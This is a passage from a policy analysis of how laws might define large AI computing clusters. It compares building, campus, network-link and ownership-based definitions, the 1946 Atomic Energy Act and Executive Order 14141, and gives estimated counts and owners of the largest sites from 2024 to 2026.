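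Epoch AI also concedes that these plants would probably not have that much power to spare, and that building in many states requires more permits and creates more points of failure. It expects companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt and to spread out only above 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI noted elsewhere that companies still plan several multi-gigawatt campuses by 2030. A definition has to work for both single-site and multi-site projects.

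### Four wordings, five arrangements

Four earlier definitions give different counts for these cases. The order uses "single datacenter", read here as one building. Pilz and colleagues require a "contiguous campus". The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal used a chain of links above 300 Gbit/s, regardless of location. MIRI's draft treaty includes, as one alternative, that the owner has networked the chips to work together.

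| Arrangement | Single building | Contiguous campus | Chain above 300 Gbit/s | Networked to work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GPUs in neighbouring buildings | Several | One | One | One |
| Gemini 2.5, as Epoch AI suspects | Two to four | One, if they share a campus | Probably one | One |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin and Atlanta | Two | Two | One, perhaps with much of Azure | One |
| Google DeepMind's 2026 test | At least four | At least four | Unclear | One |
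| Epoch AI's ring | 23 or more | 23 | One | One |

A single building is the least useful boundary for a cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) states that a training cluster with more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably spans" several buildings. At FP16, a cluster needed about 101,000 H100s to reach the order's threshold. If every company built this way and each building counted separately, almost no H100 cluster would have met the definition, even if all its machines were on one campus and trained one model.

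A denser building with newer chips easily passes the threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but a training run as large as Gemini 2.5's could have been split between buildings that each fell below it. One pod has a peak capacity of 8.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 8 bits, so the upper estimate of 20 pods comes to 1.6 × 10²⁰. With the pods divided equally between two buildings, each would have had 8.2 × 10¹⁹.

Reading "datacenter" as a campus solves this for neighbouring buildings but not for the Iowa and Nebraska sites. A regulator could instead set a distance limit, and one of 50 kilometres would probably include the three closest sites and exclude the fourth. Any such limit would be physically arbitrary, because the signal delay is 0.12 milliseconds at 24 km and 0.4 milliseconds at 80 km, and neither matters to a training step that lasts five seconds. The limit would be an administrative convenience, though an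 owner could check it on a map.

The location condition is less of a problem for very large sites. The smallest site in Epoch AI's ring would have a peak capacity of about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at FP8, so the owner would have to report all 23 sites separately. The register would list all of the hardware, and the only missing information would be that the sites work as one machine.

The chain-of-links definition has the opposite fault. Its threshold of 300 Gbit/s suits a server port but is much too low for a line between cities. It is less than half the capacity of one channel on Epoch AI's fibre pair, so almost any modern line between two datacenters meets it. In the worked example, joint training of a trillion-parameter model needed more than 200 times as much bandwidth.

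Microsoft says its Atlanta site is connected to Wisconsin, to older AI supercomputers and to "the broader Azure global datacenter footprint". If every link exceeds 300 Gbit/s, and if "data center networking" includes long-distance lines, all of Azure is one cluster. It would stay above the threshold permanently, and a room with 200 GPUs in another country would be part of it. A register with one entry per cloud company would be accurate but almost useless. Under a licensing law, Microsoft might need permission for every extension.

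A definition that counted only dedicated AI links would be narrower, since Data Center Frontier describes Microsoft's AI WAN as separate from the company's general cloud traffic. But Microsoft also wants to move work freely between its sites, so the separation may not last.

Raising the speed threshold would not solve the problem either, because a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary cloud lines would also exclude Google DeepMind's test, which trained one model over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. It is unclear whether the test would meet even the 300 Gbit/s threshold. The team used the minimum capacity available to it, which may have been a small share of a much faster cable, and the proposal does not specify whether the cable's speed or the job's share counts.

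Only the fourth wording counts each arrangement in the table as a single cluster, because it depends on what the owner connected the chips for. In these cases, the companies' own publications mostly show what that purpose was. The fourth wording also covers the most chips that do no training. In the reinforcement-learning test, the eight GPUs in the second datacenter only ran the model, but they worked on the same job as the 16 that trained it. A large company that uses its customer-facing chips for such work at night would have one cluster at night and, arguably, several during the day. A law could avoid this by defining a cluster by what the owner built the network to do, as the draft treaty's phrasing suggests. Fairwater would then count as one cluster even in a week when its two sites did separate work.

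### Adding up an owner's sites

A legislator could also ignore links and distances and add up every site that belongs to one owner, much as the withdrawn Diffusion rule added up a company's chips. This would count Google's and Microsoft's sites in full, along with all 23 sites in Epoch AI's ring if one company owned them. It would also cover companies whose sites never work together, such as a cloud provider with 30 small datacenters near its customers. That error is tolerable for a register, because such a provider already has an inventory of its chips.

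The better rule uses an owner's total computing capacity only to decide who must report, because the total does not show where the machines are. Owners above the threshold would then list their sites, the chips at each one, the capacity of the links between them, and whether they have run a single job across several sites. Listing only sites of at least 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest that outsiders can detect, would keep the list short.

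Microsoft's network supports OpenAI's work as well as its own, so counting capacity by owner would attribute all of it to Microsoft and none to OpenAI. A law could also count any site that a company has the exclusive right to use. Two companies would then sometimes report the same machines, but officials could use the list of sites to remove the duplicates.

Adding up computing power by owner also misses training runs that many separate owners share. In some projects, volunteers or small firms train a model together over the public internet. Epoch AI found that this kind of training was growing about 20-fold a year, but thought it unlikely that its organisers would gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. Bandwidth is one constraint, since a typical consumer connection uploads about 0.06 Gbit/s. Missing these runs is acceptable for a rule about the largest companies, but a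 regulator would have to watch their growth.

An owner's total computing capacity is a much worse basis for a licence or for public ownership. If a total of 10²⁰ FLOP/s required an owner to have a licence for every site, a company with one giant campus would need permission for a small server room elsewhere, while a competitor with an identical room and no campus would not. If the state took over every site of any owner above that total, it would acquire dozens of ordinary cloud datacenters. For licensing and public ownership, the law would have to return to single sites, or groups of sites that the owner has networked to work together, and state which machines belong to each group.

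## Definitions by what a site could produce: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Executive Order 14141

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the owner of almost every site that could produce material for atomic bombs. The boundary depended on how much a site could produce and how quickly, not on a fixed number. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed in January 2025, similarly defined a "frontier AI data center" by whether a company could use it to develop a model near the state of the art in a reasonable time.

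### The 1946 clause

The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency with five members, and restricted who else could own facilities for producing fissionable material. That term covered plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the Commission found could release substantial energy in a nuclear chain reaction. Under section 4, the Commission was the "exclusive owner" of all such facilities except those that met two conditions:

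- They were "useful in the conduct of research and development activities" in fields that the Act listed.
- They did not, "in the opinion of the Commission", have a "potential production rate" high enough for their operator to make the material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

The research condition excluded very little, because the listed fields ranged from nuclear theory to medical, military and industrial uses, and a facility only had to be useful for such research, whatever its owner used it for. Most cases therefore depended on the production rate. The Act left it to the Commission to judge how much material a weapon needs and what counts as a reasonable time to produce it. An owner who went to court would probably have had to show that the Commission's opinion was unreasonable, not just mistaken.

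Secrecy may explain the lack of a number. The exact amount of material in a bomb was secret in 1946, and a published production limit would have been a clue to it. Congress also wrote into the Act that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy, so the law would need revision from time to time.

The ownership clause was one of several controls. The Commission also owned all fissionable material in the country, including any that a private researcher produced, and could lend it only in amounts too small for a weapon. Even if the Commission misjudged a facility's production rate, the owner had no right to keep the material produced there.

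### A reactor on a college campus

The exception mattered in 1950, when a college asked to build its own reactor. In *Proposal of a Nuclear Reactor at North Carolina State College* (Beck, 1950), the physicist Clifford Beck described a 5-kilowatt reactor for teaching and research. He estimated it would cost $150,000 and take eight to ten months to design and build.

The Atomic Energy Commission reported that the university would pay for the reactor and that the Commission would lend it up to 1 kilogram of uranium-235 as fuel. It also explained that it had released previously secret information about low-power research reactors because they "cannot produce atomic weapons or power". This is in substance the production-rate test, although the Commission's account of the project doesn't mention a formal finding under the clause.

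By a rough calculation, the reactor was far below the threshold. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. Running continuously, a 5-kilowatt reactor produces 1.8 megawatt-days a year, so it would make less than 2 grams. At that rate, making the roughly 6 kilograms in the Nagasaki bomb would have taken more than 3,000 years. Beck's design used enriched fuel and would have made even less, so nobody had to decide what a "reasonable period" was.

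The fuel was a greater worry, because it was bomb-grade before the reactor ran. *The First Temple of the Atom*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors today, lists supplying such fuel to civilians among the hard questions of the case. The college also needed an early decision before it could commit the money. According to the NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, the Atomic Energy Commission approved the project in two steps. Construction began only after the college had dealt with the most important safety issues, and the Commission then agreed by contract to supply the fuel. It delivered the fuel after a final inspection, and the first civilian reactor started up in September 1953.

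The following year, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that required licences for new reactors. By 1955, 14 schools had applied for one, according to the NRC's *Penn State University Breazeale Reactor*. Penn State received its licence in July 1955 and North Carolina State in October, two years after its reactor had started. The current law, in the U.S. Code's *Production facilities*, keeps the production-rate exception almost word for word but adds another for any facility that the Commission licenses, so an owner with a licence doesn't need to argue about what counts as a reasonable period. North Carolina State's case was so easy that it shows little about how the test would have worked for a reactor close to the limit.

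### The frontier AI data center

The Biden administration's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14141, defines a frontier AI data center by three features:

- It is an "AI data center", meaning that its main use is developing or operating AI.
- It is "capable of being used to develop, within a reasonable time frame," an AI model.
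- That model would "approximately match or surpass the state of the art" at the time of its development, in either its performance or the computation used to develop it.

The 2025 definition sets no limits on network speed, chip numbers or numerical precision, because the ability to train a model depends on all of these. A single 200 Gbit/s cable could merge two large halls into one cluster under the 2023 order, but officials applying the 2025 definition could conclude that the cable adds nothing to what either hall can do.

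A site that serves finished models to customers also qualifies if its owner could use it for training. But the condition on main use excludes some sites that could train models. A cloud campus with 150,000 AI chips would be outside the definition if most of its work were ordinary web hosting.

The order also defines a data centre as one or more structures, or a dedicated space within a structure. A whole campus or a single hall can therefore count as a data centre, so officials would still have to choose which to assess.

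The words "either to performance or to the computational resources" in the definition create a larger gap. A company can fine-tune a leading model released for download, using a tiny fraction of the original computation. If this counts as developing a model, a few racks could produce a model whose performance matches the state of the art. The drafters presumably didn't intend this, but the order does not define "develop".

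Executive Order 14141 used the definition to offer companies a benefit, the chance to lease federal land for frontier AI data centres. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy each had to look for at least three suitable sites, with the aim of having the data centres in operation by the end of 2027. The planned competitions for the leases could require applicants to describe their intended training, construction plans and security measures. A vague definition does little harm here, because an applicant who wants the land has a reason to show that its site would be capable enough.

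The definition is no longer in force. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 in July 2025, after 190 days, in an order on data centres that uses a 100-megawatt test instead.

### How long a cluster would need

Both texts use a test of time. For an AI cluster, the time follows from a short formula:

time needed = operations required ÷ (peak capacity × share of peak achieved)

For the operations required, the table uses 10²⁶ (the 2023 order's threshold for models) and 5 × 10²⁶ (roughly the computation that Epoch AI attributed to Grok 4). Newer models may have needed more. The share of peak is a third throughout.

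| Peak capacity (FLOP/s) | H100s at FP16 | Rubin GPUs at FP16 | Time for 10²⁶ | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 10,100 | 2,500 | 347 days | 4.8 years |
| 10²⁰ | 101,000 | 25,000 | 35 days | 174 days |
| 10²¹ | 1,010,000 | 250,000 | 3.5 days | 17 days |

The largest cluster would meet the definition on any sensible reading. The smallest would meet it only if the state of the art is 10²⁶ operations and a year is a reasonable time. If the state of the art is the higher figure, the middle cluster would meet it only if six months is reasonable.

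The same formula gives the smallest cluster that would qualify, if officials first decide what "reasonable" means:

| Time that counts as reasonable | Fewest H100s for 10²⁶ | Fewest H100s for 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 39,000 | 195,000 |
| One year | 9,600 | 48,000 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20. The 2023 order's silence on precision and sparsity caused a factor of four.

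Numerical precision still matters under this definition. At a third of their peak speed, 25,000 Rubin GPUs would need 174 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations at FP16 and 40 days at FP8. But officials can choose the format by finding out which one developers use for training, whereas under the 2023 order the choice depended on how the wording was interpreted.

The phrase "approximately match" adds to the uncertainty. If a model eight months behind the leader counts as a match, MIRI's estimate of progress in training methods implies that half as many operations are required, and the cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s needs 87 days instead of 174.

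### For and against a test of productive capacity

The main argument for such a test is that it adjusts to new technology without an amendment. If the leading models came to need 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 4.8 years to train one and would no longer meet the 2025 definition. A fixed threshold of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would still cover it, along with a growing number of ordinary sites.

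However, the 1946 clause measured a facility against the amount of material in a bomb, which doesn't grow when other countries build better reactors. The 2025 order measured a site against the best model of the day, so its standard rises as the best models improve. A cluster that no longer meets that standard can still train the model that was state of the art two years earlier, which remains dangerous if it was dangerous then.

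An AI law closer to the 1946 clause would name a dangerous capability and cover sites according to how long they would need to train a model that has it. If training such a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations today, on MIRI's estimate it would take about 6 × 10²⁵ after two years, and a cluster of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need 217 days instead of 4.8 years. The law would therefore cover more sites over time, including smaller ones. It would also be harder to apply than the 1946 clause, because the Commission knew how much plutonium a bomb needed, while nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model needs.

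The strongest objection is that owners can't work out in advance whether the law applies to them. Under the 2025 definition, an owner needs to know how much computation its competitors used, which many of them keep secret. The state of the art is also measured at the time of the model, so a company planning a site for 2027 would have to forecast the leading models of 2027. A rival's training run could change the company's legal position even if its own machines stayed the same.

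Wide discretion would also let officials favour some companies over others. They could choose a short period for one company and a long period for another, and either choice would fit the wording. Companies would have an incentive to lobby for a generous reading. Unlike the 1946 Act, the 2025 definition does not even specify whose opinion counts.

Training across several sites weakens the test further. Epoch AI's hypothetical ring of 23 data centres could use 5 × 10²⁸ operations to train a model in about 100 days. The largest site would need about three years to train that model alone, and the smallest more than eight. Each site might therefore fail to count as a frontier AI data center, even though together they could train a model that would be the state of the art.

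An agency could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing two numbers each year, the number of operations required and the period it considers reasonable. If it also stated the precision and the share of peak, owners would have an ordinary threshold in FLOP/s for that year. The 1946 Act is a modest precedent, since it required the President to decide at least once a year how much fissionable material the government should produce. But an agency might neglect the task, as the Commerce Department did with the thresholds in the 2023 order.

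Advance rulings would also help. North Carolina State obtained a conditional decision before it spent its money, although that decision covered safety and fuel, not ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, so an agency could probably handle such requests one by one, though it could not do so for thousands of small clusters.

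### Where the proposals draw the line

The strictest proposals for controlling AI hardware use fixed numbers, and most would leave the machines privately owned. The table compares them with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and Executive Order 14141.

| Text | Where the line falls | Who may own or use what is above it |
|---|---|---|
| Act of 1946 | Enough material for a weapon in a reasonable time | The Commission owns it, and contractors may run it |
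| Executive Order 14141 | A model near the state of the art in a reasonable time | Companies own it, on leased federal land |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a licence, 10¹⁹ for a ban | Licensed owners up to the ban, nobody beyond it |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a licence, 10²⁰ for a ban | Licensed owners up to the ban, nobody beyond it |
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or the memory limit | Owners keep the chips, in monitored facilities |
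| *Taking control* | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | One international consortium may carry them out |

*Taking control* comes closest to the 1946 model, because it reserves the most powerful work for a single body. But its limit applies to training runs, so a private company could still own a very large cluster and use it for other purposes. The MIRI treaty would let governments buy chips from their owners, but it relies on monitoring and doesn't require public ownership.

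A law that nationalised only the largest training clusters would need a much higher threshold than the licence levels in the table. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for about 100 H100s, and a state that bought every cluster that needed one would own much of the world's university computing. O'Gara and colleagues focus on developers that train with more than about 100,000 H100s, which would be a better starting point. At a third of its peak speed, one cluster of that size could perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about half a year.

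### Leased machines

Ownership matters less if other people can use the machines. The 1946 Act allowed the Commission to hire contractors to produce material in its plants. The contractors had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and get permission before subcontracting. A government that took over an AI cluster could let the previous owner keep running it under a similar contract, and the main change would be who controlled access.

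Taking over a leased cluster is harder, because the building, the servers and the right to use them may belong to different companies. The 1946 Act let the Commission acquire "any interest" in a production facility or its land. With similar wording, an AI law could let the state take the servers and leave the building with its landlord, or take over only the lease. The law would also have to specify whether a cloud site's other customers keep their contracts, which would require the government to run the cloud service for them.

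The 1946 clause tested what the "operator" of a facility could produce, while the current version refers to the "user". In a nuclear plant the two are usually the same, but in a rented cluster the cloud company may be the operator and the AI developer the user. The difference would matter if the customer with 20,000 H100s at each of five cloud companies linked them for one training run. Officials would find five modest sites if they looked at each operator and one large cluster if they looked at the user, although that cluster would have no single owner from whom the government could take it.

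### Sites that cross the line

A cluster can cross the line because its owner adds machines. Suppose an agency treats 90 days as a reasonable time and 10²⁶ as the number of operations required, which puts the line at 39,000 H100s. A company that expands from 30,000 to 60,000 would lose the whole site, including the part it had owned lawfully for years. Most companies would stop expanding at around 38,000 or start a second site. This might suit a government that wants smaller clusters, but it would defeat the purpose of one that wants to own large ones.

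A change in the threshold can also bring an existing site under the definition. The 1946 Act addressed the same problem for materials: if the Commission decided that a new material was fissionable, anyone who owned some lost title to it and received compensation. A similar rule for clusters would be workable if officials rarely changed the threshold. But a threshold tied to a fixed capability would keep falling as smaller sites became able to reach it, and the state would have to keep buying those sites.

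A standard tied to the state of the art has the opposite problem, because a cluster the government buys may no longer qualify a few years later. The law would need to specify whether the government then keeps the cluster, sells it or offers it back to the former owner. Requiring approval for large expansions would make these problems easier to manage, since the government could decide whether to buy before the company paid for the new machines.

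### Compensation

The 1946 Act promised "just compensation" to owners of production facilities that the Commission took. Compensation cost little because the government had built the main plants itself during the war. Private companies own most of the large AI clusters. At the typical cost Epoch AI gives, $30 billion per gigawatt, buying even a few of the largest would be a major expense for a national government.

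The price would also be hard to set because hardware loses value quickly. The H100 servers for a cluster at the 2023 order's threshold cost about $5 billion, while a whole 75-megawatt Rubin site with the same FP16 speed would cost roughly $2.3 billion. An owner could claim the original cost, the lower cost of replacement, or the profits it expected from its customers. Market prices would help little, because a law that lets only the state own such clusters leaves no other buyers.

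The 1946 Act gave the Commission both the production plants and the material they produced. A law that covered only clusters, with compensation for the hardware, would leave the trained models with the company, which could copy their weights to another site before handing over the building.

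## How many sites each definition catches

No government has published a list of large AI computing sites, so estimates of how many sites a definition would catch have to rely on private research. The best public census is the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Pilz and colleagues compiled and Epoch AI publishes. It runs up to early 2025. For later years, Epoch AI has a separate database of the largest AI data centres, with estimates of how each has grown.

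### The census and its 1 per cent rule

Pilz and colleagues included a system if it had AI chips, stood on one contiguous campus and, on the day it began operating, reached at least 1 per cent of the speed of the fastest known system. They calculated speed by multiplying the number of chips by the chip's highest dense performance rating among the 32-, 16- and 8-bit formats.

The threshold, one per cent of the leading cluster's speed, therefore rose from the equivalent of fewer than 40 H100s in January 2019 to 2,000 in March 2025. The leader in 2019 was Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 chips. Colossus, the leader in 2025, was more than 50 times as fast.

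The researchers ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and used a language model to pick out the systems mentioned in the articles. They added entries from existing lists of supercomputers, then looked up each system's chips, owner, location and start date by hand. This gave them 501 systems from 2019 to February 2025 and 225 from earlier years.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity, none of Apple's, and about half of the systems that companies used for the 25 largest known training runs. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the dataset probably overstates the government share. Pilz and colleagues trust their figures for countries more, because they could check them against other data. The United States had about 75 per cent of the recorded performance and China about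 15 per cent.

Epoch AI creates a new entry when an owner substantially upgrades a cluster, so one site can have several entries.

Epoch AI stopped raising its threshold in line with the leading cluster after 2024. *Inclusion*, its page on the dataset's criteria, lists a minimum of only 1,000 H100-equivalents for systems built after that year, which was 1 per cent of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. By late November 2026 the largest site had 1.475 million H100-equivalents, so a 1 per cent threshold would have been 14,750. Epoch AI now marks the whole dataset as deprecated and sends readers to its database of data centres.

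### Counts from 2024 to 2026

The counts below come from the site-by-site estimates behind a June 2026 Epoch AI analysis. They use dense FP8 speed, but a site with H100 or Blackwell chips has the same number of H100-equivalents at FP16. The last column includes the expansions Epoch AI expected as of June.

| Test | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 11 June 2026 | End of 2026, as expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
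| 10²⁰ FLOP/s at FP8 (50,500 H100-equivalents) | 5 | 21 | 34 | 43 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 | 11 | 25 | 34 |
| 100 megawatts of facility power, roughly | 1–5 | 11–21 | 25–34 | 34–43 |
| A third of the leading site's capacity | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents catches nearly the same sites as the 2023 order's threshold counted at FP16. Up to June 2026, the only site that met one threshold but not the other was Colossus as it opened in 2024.

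The megawatt figures are ranges because Epoch AI's June data give computing capacity but not power. A 100-megawatt facility holds at least 49,000 H100s, or Blackwell chips worth about 101,000 H100-equivalents. The low figure in each range applies if every site uses Blackwell chips, and the high figure applies if every site uses H100s.

Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing capacity for most sites to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. With errors of that size, the June count could be from 30 to 38 at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and from 18 to 30 at 100,000 H100-equivalents.

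Later data include corrections to the June figures. A September copy of Epoch AI's data, republished on the website Globaia (2026), lists Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in northern China at 31,885 H100-equivalents, compared with about 130,000 in June. It also includes a CoreWeave site in Norway that passed 10²⁰ FLOP/s in July 2025 but is missing from the June data. Together, the two corrections leave the number of sites above 10²⁰ FLOP/s unchanged.

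Sites that nobody has found are a larger problem. In June, Epoch AI had located 5.2 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. If the remaining 15 million were all in sites of exactly 10²⁰ FLOP/s, almost 300 more sites would meet the threshold. The real number is certainly much lower, because Epoch AI looked for the largest sites first and many of the remaining chips are in small ones. Epoch AI has added sites since June, so some of the growth in any count over time comes from better searching.

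Construction plans also change. Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to reach a million H100-equivalents in October, but in late November it estimated 770,000. QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, was due to have 990,000 by mid-November but was not among the five largest sites at the end of the month.

Nobody can give a useful count of the sites above the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, which is 16 H100-equivalents. All 99 sites in Epoch AI's database exceed it, so the count is at least 99. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 3.36 million chips to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Those chips alone could form almost 200,000 covered clusters of 17 H100-equivalents each.

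### Who owns the largest sites

At the end of November 2026, the five largest sites by computing capacity were all in the United States, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI, which earlier sources call xAI, owns the largest.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
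| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Of the 25 sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents in June, Google owned seven, Meta and Microsoft four each, Amazon three and SpaceXAI two. Twenty-three were in the United States. The other two were a site in Johor, Malaysia, run by the data centre company DayOne, and the Alibaba site whose estimate Epoch AI later lowered.

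China's largest known sites are much smaller than the largest American ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in early November. A law that copied an American threshold could therefore cover dozens of sites in the United States and one or two in China. The real gap may be smaller, because the search for sites has concentrated on the United States.

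### Why a share of the leader is steadier

A threshold set at a third of the leader's capacity covers nine sites at each of the last three dates in the table of counts. Over the same year, the number of sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents rises from 11 to 34.

If every site doubles its capacity, each site keeps the same share of the leader's capacity. Under a fixed threshold, doubling every site has the same effect on the count as halving the threshold. Sites don't all grow at exactly the same rate, but the big companies buy each new generation of chips at about the same time, so their sites' shares change much less than their capacities.

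A threshold set at one per cent of the leading site suits a census, since it covers almost everything in the database, while a threshold of a third covers only the leading site's direct competitors.

The total stays steady, but the sites that count change. Within a few days at the end of November, Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 from 1.11 million H100-equivalents to 1.475 million, which raised the threshold of a third of the leader's capacity from 371,000 to 492,000. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had about 450,000 in the June data. If it still had that many, it would have fallen below the threshold that week because of a change at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Operators should not gain or lose licences this way, so a law using a share would need to fix the leader's capacity on one date each year.

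### Five sites under every definition

The next two tables compare the definitions on the same five sites. The 25,000-chip cluster is about the size of the European Union's larger "AI factories", which have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents, according to Sieker (2025), a policy brief for the think tank interface. CoreWeave's Norwegian site is almost exactly at the 2023 order's threshold at FP8. The linked pair is two campuses 50 kilometres apart, joined by a 400 Gbit/s link. Facility power is 1.4 times IT power for every site.

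| Site | Chips | Peak at FP8 (FLOP/s) | Facility power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University cluster | 500 H100s | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| Commercial cluster | 25,000 H100s | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 51 |
| CoreWeave Norway | 20,096 Blackwell GPUs | 1.005 × 10²⁰ | 59 |
| Colossus 2 | Equal to 1,475,000 H100s | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 1,740 |
| Linked pair | 30,000 H100s on each campus | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ each | 61 each |

The results below use dense FP8 speeds, except for the export-control test, which specifies 64 bits. They ignore which country a site is in and assume that all of its load is new and serves AI. A "yes" means the site is large enough for the definition to cover it.

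| Definition | University | Commercial | Norway | Colossus 2 | Linked pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110: 10²⁰ FLOP/s in one datacenter | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bureau's 2024 proposal and SB 1047: 10²⁰ FLOP/s over fast links | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one |
| Export controls: 100 petaflops at 64 bits in a fixed volume | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each |
| 100,000 chips or H100-equivalents | No | No | No | Yes | No |
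| Order of July 2025: over 100 megawatts | No | No | No | Yes | Only as one facility |
| Texas S.B. 6: over 75 megawatts | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| FERC's suggestion and New York: 50 megawatts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each |
| Senate bill: over 20 megawatts, with dense racks or liquid cooling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licence | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No | Licence | Ban | Ban | Licence, or ban as one system |
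| MIRI's draft treaty: over 16 H100-equivalents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order 14141: time to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a third of peak | 48 years | 351 days | 173 days | 6 days | 146 days together, 292 apart |
| Epoch AI's 1 per cent of the leader | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, each |

The table omits the withdrawn Diffusion rule because it limited total computing power for countries and companies. It also omits the state laws on developers because they apply regardless of the hardware a developer uses.

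The tests disagree for these reasons:

- The 2023 order leaves out the linked pair, and both rewrites include it, because only the order requires the machines to be in one datacenter.
- The Norwegian site passes at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and fails at 100,000 H100-equivalents because the FP8 version of the order's threshold is only about half as high.
- The export-control test includes the commercial cluster because 2,942 H100s reach 100 petaflops at 64 bits.
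- The July 2025 order covers the pair only if officials call two campuses 50 kilometres apart one facility, whereas the Texas act counts the load at a single site.
- The commercial cluster passes the 50-megawatt test only because its cooling is inefficient, since with an overhead of 1.2 it would draw 44 megawatts.
- *A Narrow Path* bans the commercial cluster and *Keep the Future Human* would license it because their ban levels differ by a factor of ten.
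- The university needs a licence under *A Narrow Path* but is 1 per cent below the level at which *Keep the Future Human* requires one.
- Order 14141 gives no answer for the three middling cases until somebody decides how many months are reasonable.

At FP16 the Norwegian site's capacity falls to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It would then be outside the order and both rewrites, and under *Keep the Future Human* it would need a licence instead of facing a ban. The linked pair's combined capacity would fall to 5.9 × 10¹⁹, so the Bureau's proposal and SB 1047 would not cover it. The other three sites' yes-or-no results in the table would not change. Even at FP8, the Norwegian site's official status would be in doubt because it passes by only half a per cent. Its estimated chip count matches what a 42-megawatt building could power, so Epoch AI probably calculated the count from the power instead of getting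 it from CoreWeave.

The definitions also disagree about sites with weaker chips. According to Globaia's copy, Alibaba's Zhangbei site has 213,211 of NVIDIA's slower H20 chips and 169 megawatts of IT power. It passes a 100-megawatt test and a raw chip-count test of 100,000, but its peak capacity of 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at FP8 is below the order's threshold. A CoreWeave site in Dalton, Georgia, has slightly more computing capacity on 28 megawatts.

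Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, puts Huawei's Horinger site at about 112,000 chips, 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site therefore meets the raw chip count, the 100-megawatt test and the order's capacity threshold at FP8, but falls short of a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A raw chip count or a power threshold would help a government that wanted to include Chinese sites in a treaty, but for the same reason both are misleading measures of what those sites can do.

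### Covering only the ten or twenty largest sites

For each measure, the table shows the threshold that would have covered only the ten largest sites, or only the twenty largest, in June 2026. The last column gives growth rates for the leading sites.

| Measure | Ten sites | Twenty sites | How the leading sites change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak capacity at FP8 (FLOP/s) | 4.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | Record doubles every 7 months |
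| H100-equivalents | 215,000 | 135,000 | Record doubles every 7 months |
| IT power (megawatts) | 170–270 | 110–170 | Record doubles every 10 months |
| Number of Blackwell GPUs | 85,000 | 53,000 | Chip count doubles about every 18 months |
| Time to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 41 days | 65 days | Depends on the size of training runs |
| Share of the leader's capacity | 28 per cent | 18 per cent | Little change since the end of 2025 |

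The power figures are ranges because computing capacity per megawatt varies between about 790 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle and 1,240 at Abilene.

A fixed capacity threshold goes out of date within months. At the end of 2025, a threshold of 145,000 H100-equivalents would have covered ten sites. By June 2026 it would have covered 19, and if sites open as Epoch AI expects, it would cover 28 by the end of the year. To keep the number at ten, legislators would have had to raise the threshold to about 215,000 in June and would have to raise it to about 320,000 in December.

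The threshold that covers twenty sites rose even faster, from 62,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents over the same year. Companies are building many mid-sized sites, although Epoch AI's better coverage may explain some of the change. A threshold kept at 62,000 would have covered 32 sites by June.

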